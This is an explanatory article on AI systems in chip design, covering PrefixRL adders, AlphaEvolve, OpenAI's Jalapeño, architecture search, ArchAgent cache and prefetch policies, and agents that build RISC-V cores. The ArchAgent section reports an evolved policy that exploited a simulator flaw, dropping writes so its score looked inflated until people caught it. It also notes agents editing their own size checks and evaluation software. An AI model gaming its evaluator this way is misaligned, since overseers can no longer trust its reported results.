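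Tuning programs rearrange existing circuits, but researchers at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, used a program called PrefixRL to design new ones, starting with adders.

To add two binary numbers, a circuit adds each pair of digits and passes any carry to the next position, as a person does on paper. In the simplest adder, the last of 64 positions cannot be finished until the carry has travelled through all the others. Faster adders work on groups of neighbouring positions at the same time. For each group, the circuit only has to compute whether the group produces a carry of its own and whether it would pass on a carry that came in from the right. A few gates can combine the results for two neighbouring groups into the results for the merged group. The order of the merges does not change the answer, so designers can choose it.

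With four positions, the simplest adder makes three merges, one after another. A faster adder merges the third and fourth positions while it merges the first and second. It needs four merges but finishes in two steps. Each extra merge takes up area but can save time.

An engineer can draw any such adder as a graph, with a point for each merge and lines for the connections. A 32-bit adder has 465 places for optional points, which allows up to 2^465 combinations, though not all are valid. Engineers have known good regular patterns since 1960, but nobody can check every combination.

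In *PrefixRL*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to edit these graphs. Each practice session starts from one of two standard adders. At every step, the program adds or deletes one point, and a fixed procedure puts in any missing points so that the graph still adds correctly. A synthesis tool turns the graph into gates and optimises them, and the program measures the circuit's area and delay. The network's rewards are the reductions in area and delay since the previous step. From these, it learns to predict how much each possible edit will eventually reduce area and delay. The researchers trained versions with 15 different weightings of area against delay, producing adders that ranged from small and slow to large and fast.

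The 32-bit adders beat every earlier design in the comparison, but they saved only 2 to 8% of the area at most speeds, and 16.0% at one very fast setting. The 64-bit adders saved more, with 12 to 20% over the middle of the speed range and a maximum of 30.2%. These results used an open 45-nanometre cell library. Roy and colleagues then tested seven of the adders with a commercial synthesis tool and an 8-nanometre library, neither of which had been used in training. The adders were still smaller and faster than the tool's own, except at the tightest of 12 speed targets.

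One of their experiments is relevant to the dispute about proxy costs. They trained another version of PrefixRL on a simple formula for area and delay, without the synthesis tool. By that formula, its adders used 11.7% less area at the fastest setting than those other researchers had found with simulated annealing. After synthesis, however, both sets of adders were worse than a standard design from 1960. A program that learns to score well on a rough formula can produce a worse circuit than a standard design, even for something as small as an adder. PrefixRL could avoid this problem by training on synthesis results, because synthesising an adder takes only about 17 seconds for 32 bits and 36 seconds for 64. A full layout takes far too long to measure after every move.

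The comparison doesn't show how much of PrefixRL's advantage comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the better score, because annealing used only the rough formula. Roy and colleagues consider annealing too slow to use with the better score, since it tries one change after another, and 100,000 tries at 17 seconds each would take about 20 days. But Cheng and colleagues later ran 80 annealing searches in parallel for macro placement, so someone could probably test annealing with that score. The result on the formula suggests that learning contributes something.

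Nvidia went on to use AI-designed circuits in its Hopper generation of graphics processors, which contains nearly 13,000 instances of them, according to its *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An instance is one copy, so these could be many copies of a small number of designs. Nvidia does not say what share of the chip the circuits occupy, or how much smaller or faster they made it, but it reports that the best AI-designed 64-bit adder took up 25% less area than a leading EDA tool's adder with the same delay. Training for the 64-bit case took over 32,000 GPU-hours, with 256 ordinary processors per GPU to run the synthesis. That is a lot of computing for an adder, but Nvidia has to run the training only once and can then copy the circuit.

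Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in March 2026 that PrefixRL's circuits were 20 to 30% better than human designs (*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*). His figure matches the larger savings in the 2022 results, but not the typical savings for 32-bit circuits.

Dally also described NVCell, a program that draws standard cells. Nvidia needs 2,500 to 3,000 new cells each time it moves to a new manufacturing process. One part of NVCell proposes layouts by recombining and altering earlier ones. A second part, trained by reinforcement learning, fixes places where the layout breaks the factory's rules, such as wires that are too close together. It receives a reward for every violation it clears and a small penalty for every step. The job used to take eight engineers about ten months, and now takes one GPU a night. Dally said the cells match or beat human-designed ones on size, power and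 speed. The labour saving is the more striking claim, and also easier to believe, because a rule checker can confirm that each cell follows the rules.

### AlphaEvolve and a circuit in Google's TPU

PrefixRL can only edit graphs of one family of circuits. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, uses language models to edit any kind of code, including code that describes hardware.

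A person supplies a working program to start from, instructions, and an evaluator, which is a second program that tests and scores candidates. AlphaEvolve then repeats three steps:

1. **Propose.** It picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt. A language model suggests changes to the code.
2. **Test.** The evaluator runs each new version, checks whether it is correct and gives it a score.
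3. **Select.** The best correct versions go into the database, where they can serve as starting points for later prompts.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. AlphaEvolve also keeps programs that differ from the best one, because it could get stuck if it always built on the best, as annealing would if it accepted only improvements. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways of maintaining this variety: evolving several separate populations, and keeping good programs of different types, such as short and long ones.

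AlphaEvolve suggested a code change that removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication in Google's TPU, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily. As a simple example of an unnecessary bit, a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers doesn't need a ninth output bit, which would always be zero because the largest product, 15 × 15 = 225, fits in 8 bits. After checks confirmed that the new circuit still computed the same results, Google put the change into a TPU that was then in development.

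Google DeepMind did not publish the size of the saving. It may be small, because synthesis tools also remove logic that has no effect on the output, so shorter code does not always lead to a smaller circuit. The example is stronger evidence that a language model can find a correct improvement to expert code than that the improvement noticeably affected the chip.

By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its next TPUs, according to the update in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, described a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the silicon. He may have meant the circuit from 2025 or a new one. The update again contains no measurement of the gain.

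### Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits

OpenAI has published more numbers. At Hot Chips, an annual conference where companies present new processors, its engineers compared AI-improved parts of its Jalapeño chip with human baselines. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that they had used an internal AI model with XLS, a hardware description language.

The largest gain was 56%, on a multiplier for BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. A circuit that multiplies pairs of 4-bit numbers and adds the products improved by 21%, and an accumulator, which keeps a running total in 32 bits, improved by 10%. These circuits are small parts of larger units. The area of the whole matrix unit, which does most of a language model's arithmetic, fell by 10%, and that of the SIMD unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, fell by 8%. Tom's Hardware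 lists all five figures.

Only the last two percentages are clearly about area. The first three could measure area, power, delay or some combination. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) add in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that OpenAI did not fully specify the test conditions, such as voltage and temperature, and that timing and power improved relative to the "initial blocks". If the human baseline was a first version that engineers would have kept improving, the comparison makes AI look better than it would against their finished work.

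Even if all the figures are about area, a multiplier can shrink by 56% while the unit around it shrinks by 10%. The unit's saving is the sum of the savings on its parts, each multiplied by that part's share of the area. OpenAI has not published these shares, so the ones in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| Part of the matrix unit | Assumed share of area | Saving on the part | Saving on the whole unit |
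|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 multipliers | 5% | 56% | 2.8% |
| 4-bit dot-product circuits | 25% | 21% | 5.3% |
| Accumulators | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Everything else | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 9.6% |

On these assumptions, the multiplier has by far the largest percentage gain but contributes less than a third of the total. Over half of the unit is made up of parts that stay the same size, such as storage, control logic and wiring.

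The gain is smaller still as a share of the whole chip. If matrix units covered 30% of Jalapeño's compute die and SIMD units another 10%, savings of 10% and 8% in those units would free 3.8% of the die. Memory, networks and other circuits take up the rest of the die. OpenAI writes in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that the better circuits let it fit in more computing power, so it did not simply make the chip smaller. A matrix unit that is 10% smaller leaves room for about 11% more units in the same space.

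OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems on three public language models. AI-designed arithmetic can explain only a small part of that advantage. Producing a response word by word depends more on how fast data arrive from memory than on arithmetic, and Jalapeño has a newer type of memory than those Nvidia systems. Shan and colleagues, who watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, also credit its architecture. Each group of cores has a fast connection to its own slice of memory, and a separate network handles the most common exchanges between groups, so the arithmetic units are idle less often. OpenAI has not claimed that AI came up with the architecture, and Tom's Hardware concludes that people remained responsible for it.

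Shan and colleagues think it is fairer to compare Jalapeño with Nvidia's newer Rubin, which has the same type of memory. Jalapeño still produced more output per megawatt in their comparison, but OpenAI supplied the numbers for Jalapeño, and both chips were at an early stage.

### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI counts nine months from "initial design" to the tape-out in November 2025, and Shan and colleagues count sixteen months from the first hires to the same tape-out. OpenAI's nine months would have begun in February 2025, but at Hot Chips it dated the architecture concept to late 2024, so the nine months must leave out at least some of the early design work. ServeTheHome describes them as the time from initial RTL to tape-out, which fits these dates better than "initial design".

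A chip usually takes two to three years from concept. Jalapeño took roughly a year, or sixteen months if the first months after hiring began count as work on the concept. Either is fast, especially for a company's first chip.

OpenAI (2026) says in the summary at the top of its June announcement that the chip went "from design to production in nine months", but the text below it refers to tape-out rather than production. Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually during 2027. They also report that a revised version of the chip, with about 25% better performance per watt, was in the factory by August 2026. If OpenAI mainly deploys the revised version, design work on the deployed product continued well after the first tape-out.

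AI could plausibly have saved time as engineers repeatedly changed the RTL, tested it and estimated the chip's area and speed. OpenAI said major changes went in up to the day it froze the RTL. Teams normally avoid this because late changes require more verification. If AI made each round of testing and measurement faster, engineers could have fit in more rounds before the freeze. OpenAI has not published how long a round took with and without AI.

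In its June announcement, OpenAI credits the speed to close work between its hardware and software engineers and Broadcom's expertise in silicon implementation, as well as to its own models. Broadcom's part matters a great deal because an experienced partner spares a new team much of the work of turning RTL into a layout that a factory can make. Shan and colleagues mention heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and a very strong team, but still take the schedule as proof that AI is speeding up chip design. The schedule can't prove that, because any of these advantages might have produced a fast project without AI.

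The evidence that AI improved the circuits is stronger than the evidence that it shortened the schedule. OpenAI has human and AI versions of the same multiplier and can measure both. To measure AI's effect on the schedule, it would need a similar team to build a similar chip with the same partner but without AI, and no company is likely to pay for that. A cheaper option would be to compare Jalapeño with the first chips of other Broadcom customers at each stage, from first RTL to RTL freeze and from RTL freeze to tape-out. If AI was the main reason for the speed, most of the time saved should be in the stages where OpenAI used it.

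## Can AI search for better processor architectures?

A chip's architecture is its set of parts and the rules for how it moves data, and its layout is where the parts go. AlphaChip and tuning programs such as Cerebrus work on designs after engineers have chosen the architecture. Mistakes in the architecture are harder to repair than mistakes in the layout. If a chip has too little memory for its programs, its arithmetic units will wait for data no matter how well they are arranged.

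Since 2021, Google's researchers have reported large gains from automated architecture search, and language models can now write new control logic for a processor. But nearly all these results come from simulators, and none of the studies reports a manufactured processor.

### A million possible chips

To automate the search, architects write a design as a vector, a list of choices h = (h₁, h₂, …) such as the number of cores and the size of each memory. A simulator estimates a score f(h, w), for instance the time that design h needs to run a workload w. The task is then to

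minimise f(h, w) over h, subject to area(h) ≤ A and power(h) ≤ P,

on the further condition that the workload runs on the design at all. Many combinations fail this condition, for example because the compiler, which translates software into the chip's instructions, cannot fit a neural network onto the chip.

This search keeps the workload fixed. If the workload is a neural network, engineers can instead keep the chip fixed and search for a network that is accurate and runs fast on it. *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zhang, Huda and colleagues, 2021) mentions EfficientNet-X, an image-recognition network whose designers replaced some operations that run poorly on existing accelerators. A joint search, which changes both the chip and the network, can find pairs that suit each other unusually well, but it involves far more combinations, and engineers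 have to train every candidate network or estimate its accuracy.

Even a search over hardware alone quickly becomes too large to try every design. A chip with six parameters and ten possible values for each has a million possible designs. If each simulation takes a minute, one machine needs about 1.9 years to try them all. A thousand machines could finish in 17 hours, but adding three more such parameters would bring the time back to 1.9 years.

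Researchers have two ways around this. A guided search uses the scores so far to choose which designs to simulate next. A surrogate model learns from past simulations and predicts a new design's score in a fraction of the time a simulation takes. Surrogates for processor design date back to at least 2006, according to Architecture 2.0's *A Map of AI-for-Architecture Work* (2026), part of an online textbook from Harvard.

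### Finding designs that work at all

Google's Apollo project tested guided search on an accelerator for "edge" devices, such as phones, that run neural networks outside data centres. The design had ten parameters and 452,760,000 possible versions. In *Apollo*, Yazdanbakhsh, Angermueller and colleagues (2021) let each of five search methods try up to 4,096 versions, less than a thousandth of one per cent of the total.

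Under an area limit of 6.8 square millimetres, fewer than 1% of random designs worked. An evolutionary method, which recombines earlier designs and makes small random changes, raised the share to 36%. A method based on surrogate models reached 80%, but about three-quarters of its proposals were repeats, and it found slower chips.

The best method under area limits combined several optimisers that shared their results. Its designs were 6.2% faster than those of Vizier, Google's general-purpose optimiser, with a limit of 6.8 square millimetres, and 24.6% faster with a limit of 4.8. These percentages compare the designs with another program's, not with an engineer's. Vizier was also a weak baseline, since only 1.2% of its proposals worked at the looser limit. The combined method may not be best for other design problems. ArchGym, a later comparison that Architecture 2.0 cites, found that no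 single search algorithm was best across different problems.

Another test compared the combined method with human judgement. The researchers used their knowledge of edge chips to narrow the possibilities to about 3,000 sensible designs and searched those systematically. The combined method matched the best of these designs with about a quarter fewer simulations. At the 6.8-millimetre limit it found a slightly better design, with only 3 megabytes of memory and more arithmetic units. The researchers' search could not have found this design because they had excluded everything below 4 megabytes.

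### Why searches find the errors in a score

A search selects the design with the best score, but that score may be wrong. Suppose 1,000 designs are all equally fast, and a surrogate predicts their speed with random errors that have a standard deviation of 10%. On average, the design that looks best will seem about 32% faster than it is, compared with about 15% if there are only ten designs. Searching more designs therefore makes the exaggeration worse unless the predictions also improve. Architecture 2.0 calls this effect the "optimizer's curse."

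Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Offline Optimization For Architecting Hardware Accelerators*, tried to counter it with a deliberately pessimistic surrogate. Their method, PRIME, trains a neural network f̂ to predict latency, the time a chip takes to run a workload. Training minimises

mean of (f̂(x) − y)² − α × mean of f̂(x⁻) − β × mean of f̂(x′).

The first term trains the model in the ordinary way to predict y, the simulated latency of a stored design x. The designs x⁻ come from an optimiser that searches for designs whose latency the current model underestimates. The designs x′ are known not to work. Because of the minus signs, training raises the predicted latency of both groups, and α and β set how strongly. An optimiser that then searches the finished model is less likely to move into regions where the model has no data.

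PRIME learned from at most 8,000 working designs from the same 452 million, and the researchers chose the slowest ones from a random sample. It then generated 256 designs for each of nine neural networks, and the researchers used the simulator to find the fastest in each set. On average, the fastest designs were 1.54 times as fast as those from the best method that had used the simulator throughout its search.

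Two of the nine networks, both for speech recognition, account for most of that 1.54 average. PRIME's chips were about six times as fast on these two, apparently because the other methods got stuck early. Across the other seven networks, PRIME's chips were about 4% faster on average, and they were slower on two. Getting unstuck is valuable, but a designer should not expect a 1.54 advantage on a typical network.

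Kumar and colleagues also report 93% less simulation time in a test on one image-recognition network. That figure excludes the simulations that produced the stored data, much as Google's six hours for AlphaChip excluded pre-training, but a company that designs chips for many networks can reuse the data. PRIME could also generate designs for networks missing from its training data. In four such tests, its designs were on average 1.26 times as fast as those from an evolutionary search.

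Pessimism about the surrogate's predictions does not correct errors in the simulator, however. If the simulator overestimates how well some kind of chip performs, PRIME will learn to overestimate it too.

### A redesigned TPU in simulation

Zhang and colleagues at Google developed FAST, a method that gives the search more freedom to change the design. The team included Mirhoseini and Goldie, who also invented AlphaChip. Their starting point was that EfficientNet-B7, an image-recognition network, used only 14.8% of the peak performance of Google's TPU-v3.

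Most of the delay came from depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel of an image separately. They made up 5% of the arithmetic but 65% of the running time. TPU-v3 multiplies numbers in 128-by-128 grids of units, and a 3-by-3 depthwise filter can keep at most 9 out of 128 busy.

Each trial in FAST has three steps. Vizier proposes a chip design from about 10¹³ possibilities. A simulator searches for an efficient order for that chip to do the work. Another program then selects which data to keep in on-chip memory, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from outside. A trial took between ten minutes and two hours, and each experiment ran 5,000 of them.

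One of the designs that FAST found for EfficientNet-B7 appears below next to a simulated TPU-v3 on the same manufacturing process.

| | Simulated TPU-v3 | FAST design |
|---|---|---|
| Grids of multipliers | 4 of 128 × 128 | 64 of 32 × 32 |
| Peak performance (trillion operations per second) | 123 | 131 |
| Bandwidth to outside memory (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 448 |
| Main on-chip memory (mebibytes) | 32 | 128 |
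| Images per second | 210 | 733 |
| Images per second per watt of peak power (TPU-v3 = 1) | 1 | 3.9 |

Both chips have 65,536 multipliers. FAST divided them into smaller grids that small filters can fill more easily, and used chip area for memory. It could then halve the bandwidth to outside memory. Fetching everything from outside memory would have left the design waiting for data 63% of the time, but keeping data on the chip cut this to 9%.

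Across the networks tested, designs made for a single network had 3.7 times the performance per watt of the simulated TPU-v3 on average, while one design meant for five networks reached 2.4 times. Some of the improvement came from FAST's choices about the order of work and the use of on-chip memory, which made the existing TPU-v3 hardware 1.7 times as fast in simulation. However, Zhang and colleagues warn that some of these schedules might require hardware changes.

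The simulator's speed estimates for TPU-v3 were within about 8% of measurements on average, and usually slightly too high. An 8% error can't explain a factor of 3.7, and comparing two simulated chips cancels some of the error. But the team could check the simulator only against a chip that existed. It may be less accurate for a chip with 64 small grids, and in 5,000 tries the search could have found a design whose speed the simulator overestimates.

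FAST's designs were not ready for production. They lacked TPU-v3's support for training networks across thousands of chips. A new chip also takes years to develop, so a design tailored to the image and language networks of 2021 would have arrived when many customers wanted to run much larger language models.

On Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, FAST's designs would recover their development costs after about 2,200 to 3,500 chips. A chip with S times the performance per dollar saves a fraction (S − 1)/S of what the old chips cost, which is a third at S = 1.5 and 99% at S = 100. A company would therefore save more by replacing 8,000 chips with the first design than by replacing 2,000 with the second. This favours a design that serves several networks, and so can replace more chips, even if it is slower on each network.

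### ArchAgent writes a cache policy

Apollo, PRIME and FAST choose from options that people have listed, but a language model can also write new ones. AgentDSE, a 2026 system that Architecture 2.0 describes, stays close to the older approach: an agent chooses a configuration, runs the simulator and uses the result to choose the next one. ArchAgent does write new logic. Researchers at Berkeley and Google built it on AlphaEvolve, in which language models edit code and an automatic test determines which versions are kept.

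*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applied AI search to the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of data a processor may need again soon. When the cache is full, the processor must throw out one block of data to make room for another. A simple rule, least recently used (LRU), throws out the block that has gone unused for longest. The ideal choice is the block whose next use is furthest in the future, but the hardware cannot know which block that is. Mockingjay, a policy published in 2022, uses the instruction that fetched a block to estimate when the block will next be used.

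ArchAgent began with Mockingjay's code and wrote new policies in C++ for ChampSim, a processor simulator that replays recorded traces of real programs. The simulator scored each policy by how many instructions the processor completed per cycle. Each policy could use at most 48 kilobytes of extra storage.

On SPEC 2006, a set of standard test programs, Mockingjay was 7.0% faster than LRU. After 18 days, ArchAgent had a policy that was 8.0% faster than LRU, or 0.9% faster than Mockingjay. The policy penalised instructions that tend to fetch data that isn't used again, and protected frequently used blocks. When many requests missed the cache, it also applied stricter criteria for admitting new data.

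ArchAgent did better in a four-core test using traces from Google's data centres. Within two days it produced a policy that was 8.2% faster than LRU. The best earlier policy, SHiP, was 2.9% faster than LRU, which gives the advertised improvement of 5.3 percentage points. The test included prefetching, where the processor loads data before a program needs them. Without prefetching, the improvement was 3.1 points.

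The two results differ mainly because existing policies left more room for improvement on Google's traces. Researchers have worked on SPEC for so long that existing policies reach about 90% of the best possible hit rate, the share of requests that the cache can answer. On Google's traces, Mockingjay was 9.5% slower than LRU. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to deep chains of function calls and frequent switching between tasks. For example, a copying routine might handle small, often-used data in one part of a program and a long stream of data in another, but a policy that uses only the instruction treats both the same way.

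ArchAgent's winning policy dropped Mockingjay's method and resembles SHiP with two changes. It labels the entries in its prediction table so that different instructions are less likely to share one by accident. It also learns each time the processor looks for data, whereas SHiP learns only when a block leaves the cache. Both changes are sensible and easy to understand, and nobody gave a human team the same traces and time, so the 5.3 points don't show that engineers would have missed them. The more useful result may be that a company with unusual programs could get a better policy quickly.

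In both tests, ArchAgent developed and validated its policies on the same programs, though it ran them for longer in the final check. A policy might therefore suit those programs better than others. This problem matters most for a further version, in which ArchAgent tuned 13 settings separately for each SPEC program. That version beat Mockingjay by over 2%, but it was tuned and tested on identical runs.

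### What people still supplied

People did a great deal before the two-day run, which proceeded "without human intervention". They chose the problem, the traces and the score, and wrote prompts with background on earlier policies and the simulator. They supplied Mockingjay as a starting point, after simpler ones had led to slower progress. Afterwards, they checked by hand whether the winning policies could work in hardware. For the SPEC policy, they also switched on the new features one at a time to learn which helped.

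"There is still a lot of human guidance," Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, told Tom's Hardware. He said people supply the high-level ideas and the language model works out the details. Gupta and colleagues calculate that ArchAgent was three to five times as fast as the people who developed earlier policies. They compared ArchAgent's running time with the researchers' own estimates of their development time. ArchAgent also had the advantage of starting from the best human-designed policy.

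People also had to catch a false result. ChampSim does not allow a processor to skip the last cache when it writes data. A check in the code enforces this, but the compiler removes the check when it builds the fast version of the simulator. An early ArchAgent policy skipped the cache anyway, and the data vanished. A real processor that worked this way would lose its users' data. In the simulator, the lost writes saved cache space and memory traffic, so the policy seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3 to 4%, several times the real gain on SPEC.

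The policies are still models in ChampSim, a simulator that does not estimate their area, power or effect on clock speed. A chip company would have to write a policy in RTL and measure all three before it could use it.

### A narrow win at prefetching

The same group then took on a harder problem. Modern processors have several levels of cache, and each can have its own prefetcher, the circuit that guesses which data a program will need. A change at one level can undo the benefit of a change at another. In *ArchAgent v2*, Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore had the system improve the first level and freeze it, do the same for the second and third, and then adjust all three together. The search took about two months.

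They tested ArchAgent's design under the rules of a 2026 championship for prefetchers, including on programs that ArchAgent had not seen during the search. On average, it scored 3.8% above the baseline and 0.3% above BertiGO, the winning human design. With a single core and little memory bandwidth, it beat the baseline by 4.6%, compared with 2.6% for BertiGO, but with several cores it was about 1.5% slower than BertiGO. A different weighting of the tests could have reversed the overall result, and the human design might well be the better choice for a processor with several cores.

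The group also examined more than 12,000 candidates from the first stage of the search. About half contributed nothing, and some did not compile. The best score rose over time, but the average candidate stayed about as good as the baseline. Throughout the run, the language models produced ideas of mixed quality without becoming better designers, and the search kept the ideas that scored well in the simulator.

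Storage limits caused less trouble this time because a function in each candidate's code reported its size, and the system rejected any candidate over the limit. The language model had to update this function itself, so the researchers still checked the final design by hand.

Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that the design shows "limited novelty" and describe language models as good at combining existing ideas. The word "discovery" in the title of the first ArchAgent paper suggests more originality than that, although human engineers also make much of their progress by combining known ideas.

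### Circuits that break the rules of thumb

Wireless chips are a better test of whether a search can find designs that people would not. At very high frequencies, the shape of a piece of metal largely determines what it does to a signal, so architecture and layout are not fully separate. Engineers usually build these circuits from familiar shapes whose behaviour they can calculate.

Researchers at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras instead started from the behaviour they wanted. They trained a neural network to predict how a metal structure would transmit and radiate signals, replacing a slow physical simulation. An evolutionary algorithm then generated shapes, used the network to score them and refined the best ones. Like the accelerator searches, this one used a surrogate model, but it searched over geometry. The search took minutes, while conventional algorithms may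 take weeks, according to Wireless Design Online (2025).

The resulting shapes look arbitrary. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," said Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work at Princeton. Uday Khankhoje, his co-author in Madras, said in Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* that the devices contradict the usual rules of thumb. One reason may be that the search did not begin with a human design, whereas ArchAgent started from Mockingjay and used language models that had learned from people's code. Borivoje Nikolić, a Berkeley professor who worked on ArchAgent, made a related point to Tom's Hardware: engineers who move a circuit to a new manufacturing process tend to assume that its old structure is still close to the best.

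The team had a handful of its circuits manufactured, and they worked. This is stronger evidence than any of the processor studies offer, because a physical test doesn't depend on a simulator being accurate. But a few successes don't show how often the method fails. According to Electronics For You, Sengupta says that the method also produces faulty designs and that people are still essential for catching them. Faults are harder to catch if nobody understands how the circuit works, so engineers have to rely more on simulation and measurement.

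The circuits include amplifiers that work over a wide range of frequencies, but not complete wireless chips, which Sengupta named as a goal for later research. In August 2025, Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced that he would direct a $10 million project, funded by government and industry, to automate more of wireless chip design.

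## Can AI agents design a whole chip from a written specification?

PrefixRL and ArchAgent each improve one part of a chip that people chose beforehand. In 2026, startups and university groups asked language-model agents to turn a written description into a complete processor or accelerator. The agents can do this for small designs. One took a simple processor core to a finished layout in about 12 hours, and another produced an accelerator that runs language models on an FPGA. Neither design has been manufactured as a chip yet, and their value depends heavily on how well the agents checked their own work.

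### Write, test, read the errors, revise

A typical agent splits the specification into modules and writes RTL for each one, along with a testbench, the code that feeds inputs to a module and checks the outputs. It then runs conventional tools: a linter to flag suspicious code, a simulator to run the tests, and synthesis and layout software to report the area and any signals that arrive too late. The language model reads these reports, edits the RTL and runs the tools again until everything passes or the budget runs out. Some systems divide the work between agents. In *ASIC-Agent* (2025), a main agent plans the design and writes the RTL, and another configures and runs OpenLane, an open-source layout program.

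Conventional tools have to check the agent's work because language models make odd mistakes about hardware. Verkor, a startup whose agent is described below, once saw a model conclude that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a shorter critical path. That is roughly true of software, but a circuit's delay depends on the gates and wires that the code turns into. A timing tool computes that delay from the layout, and its result led the agent to correct the mistake.

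Agents have also begun to edit the software used to evaluate their designs. According to the survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a system called Self-Evolved ABC has agents rewrite parts of a synthesis program, then tests the result for correctness and for the quality of the circuits it produces. A bug that these tests missed could affect every chip later designed with the program.

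Public benchmarks cover only part of this loop. In VerilogEval, a model writes Verilog, a common language for RTL, from a description of a small circuit, and the benchmark's testbench checks the result. CVDP, a later benchmark from Nvidia, also asks models to write tests and find bugs. *AIvril* (2024), an early agent system, met its verification goals 88% of the time on the VerilogEval problems with human-written descriptions. Models have improved a lot since then. But even a perfect score on VerilogEval would leave the hardest question open, because the benchmark supplies a trusted testbench, while a company with a new chip has to write its own.

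In 2025, agents still needed regular help with larger designs. *Spec2RTL-Agent* (2025) worked from three specification documents published by NIST, the US standards institute, and still needed human intervention, though up to 75% less often than earlier methods. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025), an agent built two processors while engineers guided it, mostly during debugging and synthesis.

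### VerCore: 219 words and a very good reference

Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, runs on commercial language models that the company does not name. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how the agent built a processor core called VerCore from a 219-word document.

The short document settles most of the big design decisions. It requires a core that runs RISC-V, an open instruction set (the list of commands a processor understands), and has a five-stage pipeline, which can work on up to five instructions at once. It also limits the average instruction to 1.5 clock cycles, sets a target clock speed of 1.6 gigahertz and names the layout software. The agent also got the RISC-V manuals and Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor. Because the manuals define what every instruction does, the agent's full specification was much longer than 219 words.

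Design Conductor first wrote a design proposal and reviewed it by stepping through short instruction sequences, cycle by cycle. It then wrote and tested each module and put the modules together. It ran whole programs on both the new core and Spike, and any difference between the two meant a bug.

For example, the third value that the core wrote to a register (a small storage slot inside the processor) did not match Spike's. The agent converted the simulator's record of every signal into a table, wrote a Python script to search it, and traced the error to a jump instruction. When the core carried out the jump, it had already fetched the next instruction in memory, and it wrongly executed that instruction instead of discarding it. Without Spike, the agent would have needed the correct third value in advance.

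Once the tests passed, the agent worked on speed. It built one version that lost one cycle at each branch and another that lost two, and took both through to layout. The one-cycle version had a longer critical path but still performed better. The agent also designed a fast four-stage multiplier without being told to.

The final core runs at 1.48 gigahertz, about 7% short of the goal. It scores 3,261 on CoreMark, a small standard benchmark for embedded processors. Krishna and colleagues compare this score with that of an Intel Celeron from 2011. VerCore scores 2.2 points per megahertz, compared with 2.57 for VexRiscv, an open core that people designed. Differences in compilers and memory make this a loose comparison, but VerCore seems to be a competent core of a familiar type rather than an unusually good one.

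Calling VerCore a whole chip is also generous. Without its caches, it covers 2,809 square micrometres, so about 350 copies would fit in a square millimetre. It has no memory controller and no circuits for communicating with other chips. The paper's title calls it "Linux-capable", but the tests Krishna and colleagues name are much smaller programs than Linux, such as CoreMark.

The layout uses ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. No factory makes chips in ASAP7, so Verkor would have to redo the layout for a commercial process before manufacturing VerCore, and the clock speed would change. Kundu reports in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that Verkor had so far checked the core only in simulation and planned to show an FPGA version at a conference in July 2026.

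Verkor believes VerCore is the first complete processor that an autonomous agent took from specification to layout. Automated processor design predates VerCore. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Researchers Used AI to Design RISC-V CPU in Under 5 Hours* describes a core about as fast as Intel's 486.

### The same thing for ten dollars

Hsu, an independent researcher, soon got a similar result with far fewer resources. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, he used Anthropic's publicly available Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6 for a small part of the work, on an ordinary desktop computer. He wrote specifications of 50 to 100 lines, and the agent did the rest. His five-stage core met its timing target at 1.50 gigahertz on the first attempt. When he set a tighter target, the same RTL missed it but could run at 1.55 gigahertz.

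Hsu's core is simpler than VerCore because it has no multiplier, and the agent used an existing RISC-V example as a template for the layout settings. So the core's slightly higher clock speed does not mean his system is better. But building a working five-stage core clearly no longer requires a company's resources.

He puts the cost of four runs at $9.80, which is probably too low. The logs for the five-stage design record about 2,500 tokens (word fragments) of output, but its main module alone has 742 lines. That is little more than three tokens per line, even if none went to test code or scripts. The conclusion would still hold if the real output was 50 times the recorded 12,000 tokens, because that would add only about $9 at Sonnet's prices.

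Engineers who saw VerCore also objected that many RISC-V cores are available online, so the language models may have seen them in training. This worry is reasonable, although Krishna and colleagues call it "specious". Five-stage RISC-V cores are a standard student exercise, and a model trained on hundreds of them has a much easier task than one that must design something new.

Verkor's next project provides better evidence on this question. In *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a rebuilt agent with newer models worked for about 80 hours on VerTQ, an accelerator for TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the data that a language model keeps about the text so far. VerTQ shrinks these data by a factor of 4.3. Google had announced the method only in March 2026, and Krishna and colleagues knew of no existing hardware for it. The agent had to work out an architecture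 from the research paper, a software version of the method and about a page of instructions.

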